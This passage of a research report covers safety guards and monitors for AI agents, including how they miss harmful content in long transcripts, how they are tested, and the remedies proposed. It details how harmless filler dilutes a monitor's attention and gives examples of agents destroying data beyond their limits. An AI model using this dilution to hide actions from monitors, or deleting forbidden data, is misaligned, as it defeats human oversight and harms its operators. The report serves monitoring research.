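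Next, the researchers measured each guard's margin, which is its score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The guard answers "unsafe" if the margin is above zero. If these were the only possible answers, a margin of 2 would mean an 88% probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −1 would mean 27%. In all six guards, the average margin on unsafe inputs shrank as harmless filler was added, and in several it often fell below zero. The researchers saw no such general shift when they repeated the passage.

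They then checked whether attention, margin and recall vary together after controlling for length, using 48 data points from six guards at eight lengths. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. However, much of the remaining variation is between guards, and guards that attend more to unsafe passages may also be better for other reasons, such as their training data. The researchers describe this evidence as consistent with the mechanism rather than proof of it.

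Attention to the passage was concentrated in a few heads. In short inputs, the 5% of heads that attended to it most accounted for 28% to 52% of that attention. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) had already found that about 5% of a language model's heads specialise in copying information from earlier text, and that these heads exist before the model is trained to follow instructions.

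To find such heads in guards, *LongGuard* divides each head's attention per token on the unsafe passage by its attention per token on the filler. It calls the 5% of heads that rank highest across all lengths "guard-specialised retrieval heads". Most sit between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers. Comparing each guard with its base model suggests that safety training mostly strengthens retrieval heads the base model already has. On the longest inputs, the guards' top heads gave the unsafe passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the base models' top heads did.

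Two interventions test whether attention to the unsafe passage affects the verdict. In inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding everything except the passage and the guard's instructions raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. The guards could therefore still recognise the passage, but the surrounding text made them miss it more often. As a control, the researchers showed the guards an equal amount of filler instead of the passage, and recall fell to 24.0%. Because this control removes the passage, it can't show whether a shorter input would help a guard that still sees it. It does show that the guards flag about a quarter of these inputs without seeing anything unsafe.

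The other intervention multiplied the retrieval heads' attention to the passage. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change to an equal number of random heads slightly lowered recall, which is good evidence that the retrieval heads contribute to the verdict. But even the largest boost recovered less than a third of the recall that hiding the filler did, so weak attention in these heads accounts for only part of the failure. Another test would be to weaken the same heads in short inputs and check whether the guards begin to miss passages they normally catch.

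### Guards that read retrieved documents

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, found a related problem in much shorter inputs. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The researchers tested whether adding harmless documents to a question changes a guard's verdict on it. They used Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models (20 and 120 billion parameters), which they prompted to act as guards.

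Adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions changed a guard's verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across the guards. Of these changes, 72% turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the rest corrected a mistake. The average miss rate rose by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, and 90% of its changes were from right to wrong.

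When the guards judged a chatbot's response instead of the question, adding the documents changed 8.4% of their verdicts. She and her colleagues labelled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model changed about 15% of its verdicts, while the 120-billion-parameter version was more stable. Llama Guard 4, though larger than its two predecessors, was the least stable of the three on questions and the most stable on responses.

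A single document caused most of the flips. For the smaller gpt-oss model, the flip rate on responses rose only from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight. She and colleagues conclude that length is probably not the main cause. But the flip rate counts both corrections and new mistakes, so misses can increase even when it barely changes. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful questions that were for the worse rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten. Its miss rate was therefore still rising as more text was added, which is consistent with dilution.

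The two studies conflict on which documents do more harm. For most guards judging responses, She and colleagues found fewer flips with random documents than with relevant ones. In *LongGuard*, recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with filler on the same topic as the passage. *LongGuard* suggests that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risk. Related text could also make the guard more likely to flag anything on that topic, which would look like an improvement because recall counts only unsafe inputs.

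### False alarms on long harmless inputs

Extra harmless text usually makes these guards raise fewer false alarms. She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Adding documents changed about 14% of the verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse, so false alarms fell overall. They attribute this to harmless text pushing guards towards "safe" whatever the question, which corrects some false alarms but also makes guards miss some real harm.

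*LongGuard*'s results mostly fit this. The false alarm rate fell by an average of 1.3 points between the shortest and longest inputs across its 15 results, which include the two Qwen3Guard models in both modes. The paper's text gives this change the wrong sign. The four guards whose false alarm rates rose were also the ones that often failed to give a readable verdict, in 6.5% to 39.7% of the longest inputs. *LongGuard* counts each unreadable verdict on a safe input as a false alarm, so WildGuard's 43% is mostly due to formatting failures.

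Some other lightweight detectors do raise many more false alarms on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini's internal activations and trained most of them only on short prompts. A simple probe that averages its score over every token flagged just 0.5% of long harmless prompts, but missed 99.1% of the harmful ones because the harmless tokens pulled the average down. A probe that adds up the highest scores from anywhere in the input missed none of the harmful prompts but flagged 82.1% of the harmless ones, since it has many chances in a million tokens to find something that looks suspicious.

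The length of the training prompts also mattered. A probe that weights tokens by attention missed 87.9% of long harmful prompts after training on short ones. When its training included long prompts, it missed 1.3% and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

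## Can small models find faults in long records of an AI agent's work?

Both small and large models are poor at finding faults in an agent's transcript. The best models of 2026 usually pick the wrong step when asked where a long coding run went wrong. Most studies of this didn't test a small model, but when researchers ran small and large models on the same transcripts, the larger ones generally did better. However, in one test of the effect of transcript length, the two models that got much worse as transcripts grew had 24 and 72 billion parameters, while a cheap model's performance held steady.

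### Why reading one passage is not enough

Guard models miss more unsafe passages in long inputs, but each of those passages is recognisably unsafe on its own. A fault in an agent's work often can't be recognised from a single step. Suppose the instructions at step 1 forbid changes to the customer database, a tool result at step 30 shows that the database is on server db-2, and at step 90 the agent deletes some old tables on db-2. Each step looks harmless alone, and a reader can find the fault only by connecting all three. The number of possible comparisons also grows much faster than the transcript. Ten steps make 45 pairs, and 120 steps make 7,140.

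In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the earliest mistake that caused the failure in each of 486 failed runs. In customer-service runs, 52.4% of these mistakes conflicted with the task instructions and 46.3% with something earlier in the run, such as a tool result. In coding runs, the shares were 73.4% and 24.1%. So almost all of these mistakes could be found only by comparing a step with another part of the transcript, though that part could be as close as the previous step.

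A reader also has to work out which mistakes mattered. In 50 failed runs, the annotators counted 381 mistakes, or 7.6 per run. One mistake in each run caused the failure. Of the rest, the agent later repaired 62%, and another 7% had no effect.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and found that the last step looked correct in about 84% of the failed coding and terminal runs. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment, but the run still counted as a success. An AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions across the runs, and a keyword search would have missed 77% of them.

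### Which step went wrong?

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed work by teams of AI agents. A model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest step where a correct action, followed by correct work, would have led to success. This is hard for people too. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

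GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the right step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, but it still succeeded only 14.2% of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at finding the step was close to zero however it read them. That result comes from a test that split 58 logs by length into five groups of only about a dozen each.

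Newer models do better. Qi and colleagues tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the two parts of Who&When and five other sets of failed runs. None of the seven was small. The table shows how often they found the exact step where the fault occurred.

| Type of run | Average steps | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | 9 | 40% | 29–47% |
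| Web research | 29 | 30% | 20–35% |
| Customer service | 29 | 46% | 42–53% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | 52 | 18% | 12–28% |
| Online shopping | 52 | 22% | 14–32% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 60 | 13% | 9–19% |
| Coding | 120 | 14% | 7–17% |

Accuracy is much lower on the longest runs, but it doesn't fall steadily as runs get longer. Six of the seven models did better on customer-service runs of 29 steps than on Who&When logs of nine steps, so the kind of work matters as well as the length.

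The test may also exaggerate the effect of length. Qi and colleagues cut off long histories when they prompted these models directly, so the evidence may sometimes have been missing from the prompt. Longer runs also have more steps to choose from, so a random guess finds the right step about 11% of the time in a nine-step run and less than 1% in a 120-step run. Compared with guessing, the models did better on the coding runs, but they still picked the wrong step six times out of seven. The annotators also agreed less about the coding runs than about customer service, so some of the answers marked correct there are debatable.

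*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used much longer records, averaging about 290,000 tokens for web research and 620,000 for coding. Models had to list every error with its type and location. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, got both right for 18.3% of the errors in web research and 5.0% in coding. The coding records did not fit in the context windows of three of the models. Accuracy at locating errors fell as records got longer, with a correlation of −0.38, so length accounted for about 14% of the variation. None of the eight models was small, and all are now more than a year old.

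### Noticing a failure without finding its cause

A monitor doesn't have to name the exact step, because a person can look for the fault once the monitor flags the right transcript. But the models in Who&When and in Qi and colleagues' tests had advance information that something had gone wrong, which a monitor lacks.

Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, TRAVERSE, mixes faulty runs with correct ones. Its software repair runs average 32 steps, its terminal runs 34, and its biological data analysis runs nine. Six large models judged whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, where the first one was. The best of them found the exact step in 27% of faulty software runs, 32% of faulty terminal runs and 63% of faulty biology runs. The models were often close to the right step. GPT-5.5, for example, found the exact step in 22% of the software runs but came within three steps of it in 49%.

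Rahman and colleagues conclude that noticing a failure is easier than locating it, and that only locating it gets harder as runs get longer. Their evidence is that F1 for noticing failures reached 88% on terminal runs but only 70% on software runs of similar length. However, the best judges barely beat a judge that flags every run, which would have scored 86% on the terminal runs, where 75% contained a mistake, and 68% on the software runs, where 51% did.

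Miss rates and false alarm rates make the results clearer. The table shows both for four of the judges, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Software: misses, false alarms | Terminal: misses, false alarms | Science: misses, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29%, 48% | 3%, 70% | 18%, 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38%, 34% | 7%, 58% | 37%, 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68%, 17% | 8%, 51% | 42%, 0% |
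| GPT-5.5 | 18%, 55% | 2%, 79% | 21%, 11% |

On terminal runs, these judges caught nearly every faulty run but also flagged at least half of the correct ones. Across all six judges, balanced accuracy was 72% to 84% on the short science runs, 57% to 64% on software runs and 59% to 71% on terminal runs. The judges were therefore worse at telling faulty runs from correct ones in the two sets with longer runs, though the cause could be the type of work rather than the length. Rahman and colleagues report that, within each type of work, locating the first mistake also got harder as runs got longer, but their paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

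The same judge can also err in opposite directions on different kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the faulty software runs but flagged half of the correct terminal runs as faulty. An operator who adjusted its threshold to catch more faulty software runs would get even more false alarms on terminal runs.

These results may overstate how well monitors would work, because mistakes in failed runs tend to cluster. In software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. A judge therefore gets several chances to notice that a run has failed, while a monitor may get only one chance to catch a single harmful action in an otherwise clean transcript.

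### Small and large models on the same transcripts

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of models by size. In that study, 20 models labeled every step in 1,000 transcripts as correct, neutral or harmful. The table shows how often seven of the models agreed with human experts about individual steps and about where the first error was. The Qwen3 and Gemini models reasoned before answering.

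| Model | Parameters | Steps labelled correctly | First error correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 52.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 58.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 63.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 (later version) | 30B | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not published | 81.6% | 65.8% |

Larger models did better within each family, but Qwen3 4B beat Llama 3.3 70B on both measures. Family would matter more than size to an operator choosing among these models.

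Fan and colleagues found that every model did worse on the longest quarter of the transcripts in each dataset. Accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22 points and accuracy on individual steps by 4 to 13. Frontier models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones. Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly stable with its reasoning on but got much worse with it off, so reasoning may matter as well as size.

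This is the most direct evidence that small models lose more on longer transcripts, but Fan and colleagues report only the range of losses, not each model's loss. Their transcripts were also short, averaging about 14 agent steps even in the one of the four datasets where they were longest.

The measure for first errors can also mislead, because a model gets credit for finding no error in a clean transcript. Fan and colleagues found that, without reasoning, Qwen3 4B scored 59% on simple question answering and 29% on harder web research, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 70% and 53%. They took this as a sign that complex tasks are especially hard for small models. But the agents succeeded in 64% of the question-answering runs and only 33% of the web research runs, so the web research set probably had far fewer clean transcripts. A model that never reported an error would show a similar drop. The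 models tended to label too many steps correct, so Qwen3 4B may have been missing errors in both sets.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) used the Who&When logs to test how log length affects a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy showed no clear trend with length on the shorter set of logs, but finding the exact step at fault became particularly difficult in the very long ones. The test didn't include a large model for comparison.

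Training can make a small model better than a larger one at judging an agent's work. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with every step labelled. They had it choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On terminal tasks, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On software tasks, the figures were 78.0% and 75.8%.

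Scout had trained on the same kinds of task, which probably helped. On science tasks, which it had not trained on, choosing with Scout raised the success rate only from 50.1% to 53.2%. Choosing among attempts is also easier than monitoring in one way, since a monitor has to judge a transcript without others to compare it with. Still, the result is good evidence that a model with 4 billion parameters can judge runs of this length.

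### A length test with two versions of each run

In *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), monitors had to decide whether an assistant had leaked one customer's private data to another. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong delivery address, for example, the transcript alone may not show whose address it is. Xu therefore gave each monitor two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed between them, and told it to block the assistant's answer if it differed between the runs.

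Seven models followed this rule on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points of balanced accuracy as the transcripts grew longer. The other five, including GPT-4o-mini, held steady or improved by up to 9 points.

The average over all seven monitors declined smoothly with length, but no single monitor got a little worse each time. If two models lose 39 points and five stay the same, the average falls by 11, which an operator might accept. But an operator who had picked one of those two would have a monitor barely better than chance.

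Both models whose scores collapsed on long sessions were nearly perfect on short ones, so an operator who tested them only on short sessions would have approved them. Those high scores showed that the models could follow the rule when the two answers were close together, but not that they could find and compare answers dozens of turns apart.

The results also don't fit a simple rule about size. The two models that failed are both above this report's limit for small models, while GPT-4o-mini was in OpenAI's cheapest tier. But it was the only small model of the seven, so the test is weak evidence about small models in general. It also did badly on another of Xu's tasks, spotting assistants that change their answers to agree with the user. It scored 50% there, no better than guessing, even with two runs and a rule for comparing them.

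Xu worked alone and used synthetic transcripts, written by a program that put the answer in the middle and filled the other turns with unrelated work. The monitors were told exactly what to compare, whereas a monitor reading a real agent's transcript usually has to work out which steps are relevant. Xu reports only balanced accuracy for the length test, so it isn't clear whether the two failing models missed leaks or blocked harmless answers.

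### Monitors on very long transcripts

In tests of monitors, even frontier models miss dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often in very long transcripts than in shorter ones. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that suspicion scores no longer separate malicious transcripts from harmless ones once transcripts exceed about 30,000 tokens.

A longer transcript can therefore lead to more misses or more false alarms, depending on the monitor and its threshold. It is still unclear how much worse a small monitor would do than a large one on long transcripts. Fan and colleagues compared many small and large models, but on short transcripts, and the studies with the longest transcripts tested mostly large models. An operator choosing between an 8-billion-parameter monitor and a frontier model for 100,000-token transcripts would have to run the comparison themselves.

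## How can a small monitor be kept reliable as its context grows?

Most ways of keeping a small monitor reliable reduce how much text it has to judge at once. Each has a drawback, usually more false alarms or a risk of discarding the evidence, and researchers have tested few of them on real agent transcripts.

### Fewer, better examples

Many small models do best with only a handful of demonstrations, so the simplest remedy is to use fewer and choose them carefully. Tang and colleagues took one example from each class in turn until they had enough, so that common classes didn't crowd out rare ones. They also favoured examples worded like the requirement being classified. When each model had its best number of examples, Llama 3.1 8B matched DeepSeek-V3, a model over 80 times its size, with an F1 of 0.95.

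That score may be slightly too high, because they chose the number of examples on the same dataset they used for the comparison. Their method also failed for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, which did best with random examples, so an operator can't assume that a selection method that works for one small model will work for another.

The examples most similar to a case may not be balanced between labels. The eight closest matches to a harmless file deletion might all be labelled SAFE, which would push the monitor towards answering SAFE. An operator can avoid this by taking the four closest SAFE examples and the four closest UNSAFE ones, then shuffling them. Choosing new examples for every case takes little computation, but it prevents the software from processing a fixed set of examples once and reusing the result.

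Choosing demonstrations by similarity also works poorly for long transcripts. Most of a transcript's words describe ordinary work, so a word-matching method will find transcripts about the same kind of project rather than ones with the same fault. In Chung and colleagues' tests, similar demonstrations made models worse at problems that needed several steps of reasoning.

To choose the number of examples, an operator needs three separate sets of labelled cases: one to draw examples from, one to compare different numbers of examples, and one for the final test. Small differences in the comparison are weak evidence, because if a monitor is right about 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 60 cases has a standard error of nearly 4 points. When five examples and ten score within a few points of each other, five is the safer choice because the prompt is shorter.

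### Splitting the transcript into windows

An operator can also split the transcript into shorter windows, have the monitor judge each one separately, and flag the whole transcript if the monitor flags any window. A bad passage then makes up a larger share of what the monitor reads at one time.

But every extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags a share f of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless transcript of n windows with probability

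1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of windows and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one window in 22% of harmless 25-window transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁵). To keep that rate at 2%, it can wrongly flag only about 0.08% of windows, or one in 1,240. In practice, errors are rarely independent. A transcript about security testing might trigger false alarms in many of its windows while an ordinary one triggers none, in which case fewer than 22% of harmless transcripts would be flagged.

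A stricter threshold for each window makes the monitor miss more bad transcripts. If its suspicion scores follow bell curves, a 2% false alarm rate puts the threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the average harmless score, while a 0.08% rate puts it 3.15 above. The monitor therefore needs a d′ about 1.1 higher on windows than on full transcripts to catch as many bad ones. In *LongGuard*'s tests, Qwen3Guard-Gen's d′ fell by 1.0 between the shortest and longest inputs, so that guard would catch about as many bad transcripts with splitting as without it. Splitting would help more with a guard that stops working altogether on long inputs.

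*LongGuard* tested windows of 64 to 512 words on six guards. The table shows the average share of safe inputs the guards wrongly flagged.

| Input length (words) | 64-word windows | 128-word | 256-word | 512-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 44% | 35% | 28% | 22% |
| 32,768 | 75% | 58% | 45% | 35% |

The guards flagged 35% of the longest inputs, which contain 64 windows of 512 words. If every window had a 14% chance of a false alarm, they would have flagged almost all of these inputs. The figures imply that the guards flagged only about 0.4% of the windows that contained only filler. The rate was this low because the filler was Wikipedia text that the researchers had already screened with several guards. An agent's transcript is full of deletions, passwords and error messages that nobody has screened, so an operator should expect a higher rate.

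The researchers then built a correction that varies the window size. The guard first reads the whole input. If it judges the input unsafe, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the software splits the input into windows of the size that worked best on tuning data for inputs of that length, or leaves it whole if that worked best. This raised scores by an average of 21.79 points across six guards and five test sets. Two of the test sets contain only unsafe inputs, so a guard could score higher on them just by flagging more inputs, but the average gain on the other three was also about 22 points.

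The guards that started out worst improved the most. Two Nemotron guards improved by 40 points, Qwen3Guard-Gen improved by less than 2, and PolyGuard did not improve. The correction also makes the guards process 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many for the longest, partly because each window includes its own copy of the instructions.

On *LongGuard*'s main test set, the correction raised the average false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. The published scores imply that recall rose from roughly 55% to 85% and d′ from about 1.1 to 1.6, so the guards also got better at telling safe from unsafe inputs. Precision barely fell, but only because more than half of the test inputs were unsafe. If only 10 of 1,000 inputs were unsafe, the correction would catch about three more of them and wrongly flag 123 more safe inputs.

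### When the evidence spans windows

Each unsafe passage in *LongGuard* is recognisable on its own, so these tests can't show the main weakness of splitting. In the example of the agent that was told not to change the customer database and then deleted tables on server db-2, the ban, the tool result that names the server and the deletion could fall in three different windows. Every window would then look harmless, and changing the threshold wouldn't help.

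*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates three sources of error: missed connections between pieces of the text, confusion caused by length, and mistakes in combining the results. Splitting the text reduces only the second, and it works best when those errors grow faster than the length of the text. If they grow with the square of the length, cutting a text in half leaves each half with a quarter of the errors, so the total falls by half. If they grow in proportion to length, splitting doesn't reduce the total. When the connections between pieces are manageable, a weaker model reading the pieces separately can beat a stronger one reading everything at once.

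Overlapping windows help only when the connected steps are close together. A better fix is to put the agent's original instructions at the top of every window. A monitor could then see the instructions and any step that conflicts with them in the same window, which would cover more than half of the decisive mistakes that Qi and colleagues found in coding and customer service. This would not help with conflicts between two later steps.

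### Sharpening attention

*LongGuard*'s other correction leaves the input whole and adjusts only the small set of the guard's attention heads that focus most on unsafe passages. It divides every score in those heads by a number τ between 0 and 1 before the softmax, which widens the gaps between scores.

Dividing the attention scores by τ changes the lead Δ to Δ/τ in the earlier formula for one relevant token among n irrelevant ones. With Δ = 6 and 10,000 irrelevant tokens, a τ of 0.5 doubles the lead to 12 and raises the relevant token's weight from 0.04 to 0.94. But if a harmless passage has the highest score, this sharpening gives that passage more weight instead.

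Sharpening produced an average gain of 12.56 points, but false alarms on the main test set rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. It uses fewer tokens than splitting, at 1.5 to 1.8 times the original number, but helps much less with very long inputs. At 32,768 words, the best fixed setting raised the average F1 from 40 to 56, while 256-word windows raised it to 78. Sharpening also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an operator can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface. Unlike splitting, it lets the guard receive the whole input, so the guard can, in principle, connect distant steps.

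### Extracting the evidence first

A monitor can also work in two calls. In the first, it reads the whole transcript and copies out the relevant facts. In the second, it makes its judgment from that list without seeing the transcript. Pramod and colleagues include a monitor of this kind in their benchmark and cite earlier work in which monitors often did better when shown less.

The best evidence that recitation helps a small model comes from school mathematics. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B recite the facts of a problem from a long prompt, then solve the problem from that recitation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

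| Length of added text (tokens) | Solved directly | Recited first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| 7,500 | 43.4 | 66.7 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |

At the longest length, reciting first nearly doubled Mistral's accuracy. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points with no added text, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. The method works because copying degrades less than reasoning as a prompt grows. GPT-4o gained much less, at most 4 points on two sets of questions about collections of documents, though it started from a higher score.

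Extraction was easy in the mathematics test because all the facts were together at the start of the prompt and the model was given the question. Du and colleagues did not report the small models' results on the document questions because those models failed to find the right facts and did worse than when they answered directly. Extraction is harder still for a monitor, which has to select the relevant facts before identifying what went wrong.

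The second call can't recover anything that the first left out. If the extractor keeps each important fact 80% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of faults when it has all the facts, the monitor catches 72% of faults that depend on one fact. For a fault that depends on three, like the deletion on db-2, the rate is 0.8³ × 0.9, or 46%, assuming the omissions are independent. A program can check that every quotation appears in the transcript, which catches invented evidence but not missing evidence. To measure how much the extractor omits, an operator has to run it on bad transcripts in which someone has already marked the important steps.

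### Training the monitor

Training a small monitor on examples lets the prompt stay short, because the examples no longer have to be included in it. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on up to 153,581 labelled cases. They adjusted only a small set of added weights and used a single A100 graphics card, so many operators could afford this kind of training.

Training on examples of insecure code cut the model's miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code, where a program only appears to succeed, rose from 49% to 86%. Training on all the data still left that rate at 70%. Qwen3 8B's miss rate for specification gaming in code also rose after training on insecure code, from 43% to 90%.

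Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise. The false alarm rates suggest, slightly differently, that the 8B model learned to call nearly all code without the familiar flaws safe. Training cut the share of good cases it wrongly flagged in that category from 47% to 1%. It had little ability to detect specification gaming in the first place, and its balanced accuracy was 55% both before and after training, barely better than guessing.

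The result is just as bad for an operator, because a monitor that used to catch half of these faults, while raising many false alarms, now catches almost none. The operator could easily mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement. Other training data can shift the threshold the opposite way. After training on sycophantic answers to questions, the 4B model missed few cases of almost any kind, but its false alarm rates ranged from 64% to 93%.

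These tests cover new kinds of faults, not longer inputs. Training can also help with length, as it did for Qwen3 8B in *LongNovel*. An operator who trains a monitor therefore needs to include long transcripts in the training data, test each kind of fault separately, and reserve some kinds of fault for testing only.

### Reading activations instead of text

A probe reads activations that the monitored model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes are over 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model to classify the same prompts.

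Probes can suffer from dilution too, as did the one that averaged its score over every token. Kramár and colleagues got better results from a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as its score. A short harmful passage can then stand out in a very long prompt. After training only on short prompts, this probe missed 3.0% of harmful requests in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read the same kind of prompts as text, missed 55% of harmful requests. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but was 22 times as expensive.

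The probe was less reliable when harmful intent emerged over several turns of conversation. It missed 26% of those cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Flash also wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless conversations about security, compared with the probe's 11%, so part of the gap in missed cases comes from a difference in threshold.

Probes have practical limits. An operator needs access to the monitored model's activations, which companies rarely give customers. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to spot one kind of misuse in users' requests, so their results don't show whether a probe could find sabotage in an agent's own work. An operator may also have very few bad examples of a rare fault. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes trained on one to ten bad examples of spam or dishonesty. On average, adding many good examples worked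 better than using equal numbers of each. The advice for prompts is to balance the labels, because an excess of one can bias the monitor. Probes on larger models also needed fewer bad examples.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

In a cascade, a cheap monitor settles the clear cases and sends the rest to a larger, more expensive model. The software allows anything that scores below a lower threshold, flags anything above an upper one, and escalates everything in between.

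Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. It had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlapped. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed text rules settled 74.2% of an agent's steps and sent the rest to GPT-4.1-mini. The model costs $0.0003 per step, so the rules cut the cost of checking 1,000 steps from 30 cents to about 8. The saving would be the same if the rules settled those steps wrongly, because it depends only on how many they settle.

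A cascade therefore works only if the cheap monitor is unsure of the answers it is likely to get wrong. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this on grading students' work, with a small and a large model from each of three companies. The Gemini cascade saved the most, at 81%, but agreed significantly less well with the reference grades than the large model alone, because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. The GPT cascade saved only 49% but showed no clear loss of agreement. The Claude cascade saved 76%, and its results were too uncertain to rule out a small loss.

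Long transcripts make this problem worse. As the amount of harmless text increased, the guards in *LongGuard* shifted towards answering "safe", even on unsafe inputs. Such a guard can confidently pass a bad transcript, which then never reaches the larger model. An operator can set separate thresholds for different lengths, or send every transcript above a certain length straight to the larger model. Setting the thresholds requires many labelled cases. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) notes that an earlier method, which set its thresholds from small samples, often missed its quality target.

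### What each option costs

Suppose an operator has 1,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each and 500 tokens of instructions. The small model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and the large one costs $2 per million read. These prices are illustrative, and the table excludes the cost of writing a short verdict.

| Method | Tokens read (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
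| Small model reads each transcript once | 20.5 | $2.05 |
| The same, with six 5,000-token demonstrations | 50.5 | $5.05 |
| Small model reads 25 windows per transcript | 32.5 | $3.25 |
| Small model extracts 500 tokens of evidence, then judges | 21.5 | $2.35 |
| Probe, then large model for 10% of transcripts | 2.05 | $4.10 |
| Small model, then large model for 10% of transcripts | 22.55 | $6.15 |
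| Large model reads everything | 20.5 | $41.00 |

Reviewing false alarms can cost far more than running the monitor. If 990 of the transcripts are harmless, a monitor that reads each transcript in 25 independent windows, with a 1% false alarm rate per window, wrongly flags 220 of them. A monitor with a 2% false alarm rate per transcript wrongly flags 20. At five minutes each, the extra 200 reviews take almost 17 hours, which costs much more than the $41 to have the large model read everything.

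Giving the monitor only a window of recent messages saves money when it has to check an agent while the agent works. Suppose it checks after every second message of a 50-message run. It reads 32,500 tokens in total if it reads only the new messages each time, compared with 272,500 if it rereads the whole transcript so far.

### How to test a monitor

None of these remedies works for every model, so an operator has to test the actual monitor on the kind of transcripts it will read. The test should change one thing at a time:

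- **Transcript length.** Take the same bad action and surround it with different amounts of harmless work from real runs. Put it near the start, in the middle and near the end, and include faults whose evidence is split between distant steps.
- **Number of demonstrations.** Keep the transcript the same, and try several sets of examples in several orders. To find out whether any loss comes from the demonstrations or just from a longer prompt, replace the extra ones with unlabelled text of the same length.
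- **Model size.** Compare models from the same family and generation, with the same prompts.

At each context length, the operator should set the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of harmless transcripts, say 2%, and then compare miss rates. This shows whether the monitor has become worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The operator should also measure both error rates at the single threshold the deployed monitor will use, because a shift towards "safe" makes that monitor miss more harmful transcripts, even if a different threshold would correct the shift. The operator should count unreadable verdicts separately and record how the software handles them.

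Where the monitor raises its flag also matters. A monitor that wrongly flags 22% of harmless transcripts will flag about 22% of bad ones even if it never detects the fault. To avoid crediting these chance flags, Pramod and colleagues count only flags raised between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is below 5%, an operator needs to test it on about 60 bad cases at each context length, with no misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all of n bad cases with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. If the monitor misses one case, the operator needs 93 in total, and if it misses two, 124.

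A good monitor can easily fail the smallest version of this test. One with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 cases, so it makes sense to collect more than 59. The cases also need to differ from each other, because sixty versions of the same deleted log would test only how well the monitor detects that deletion.

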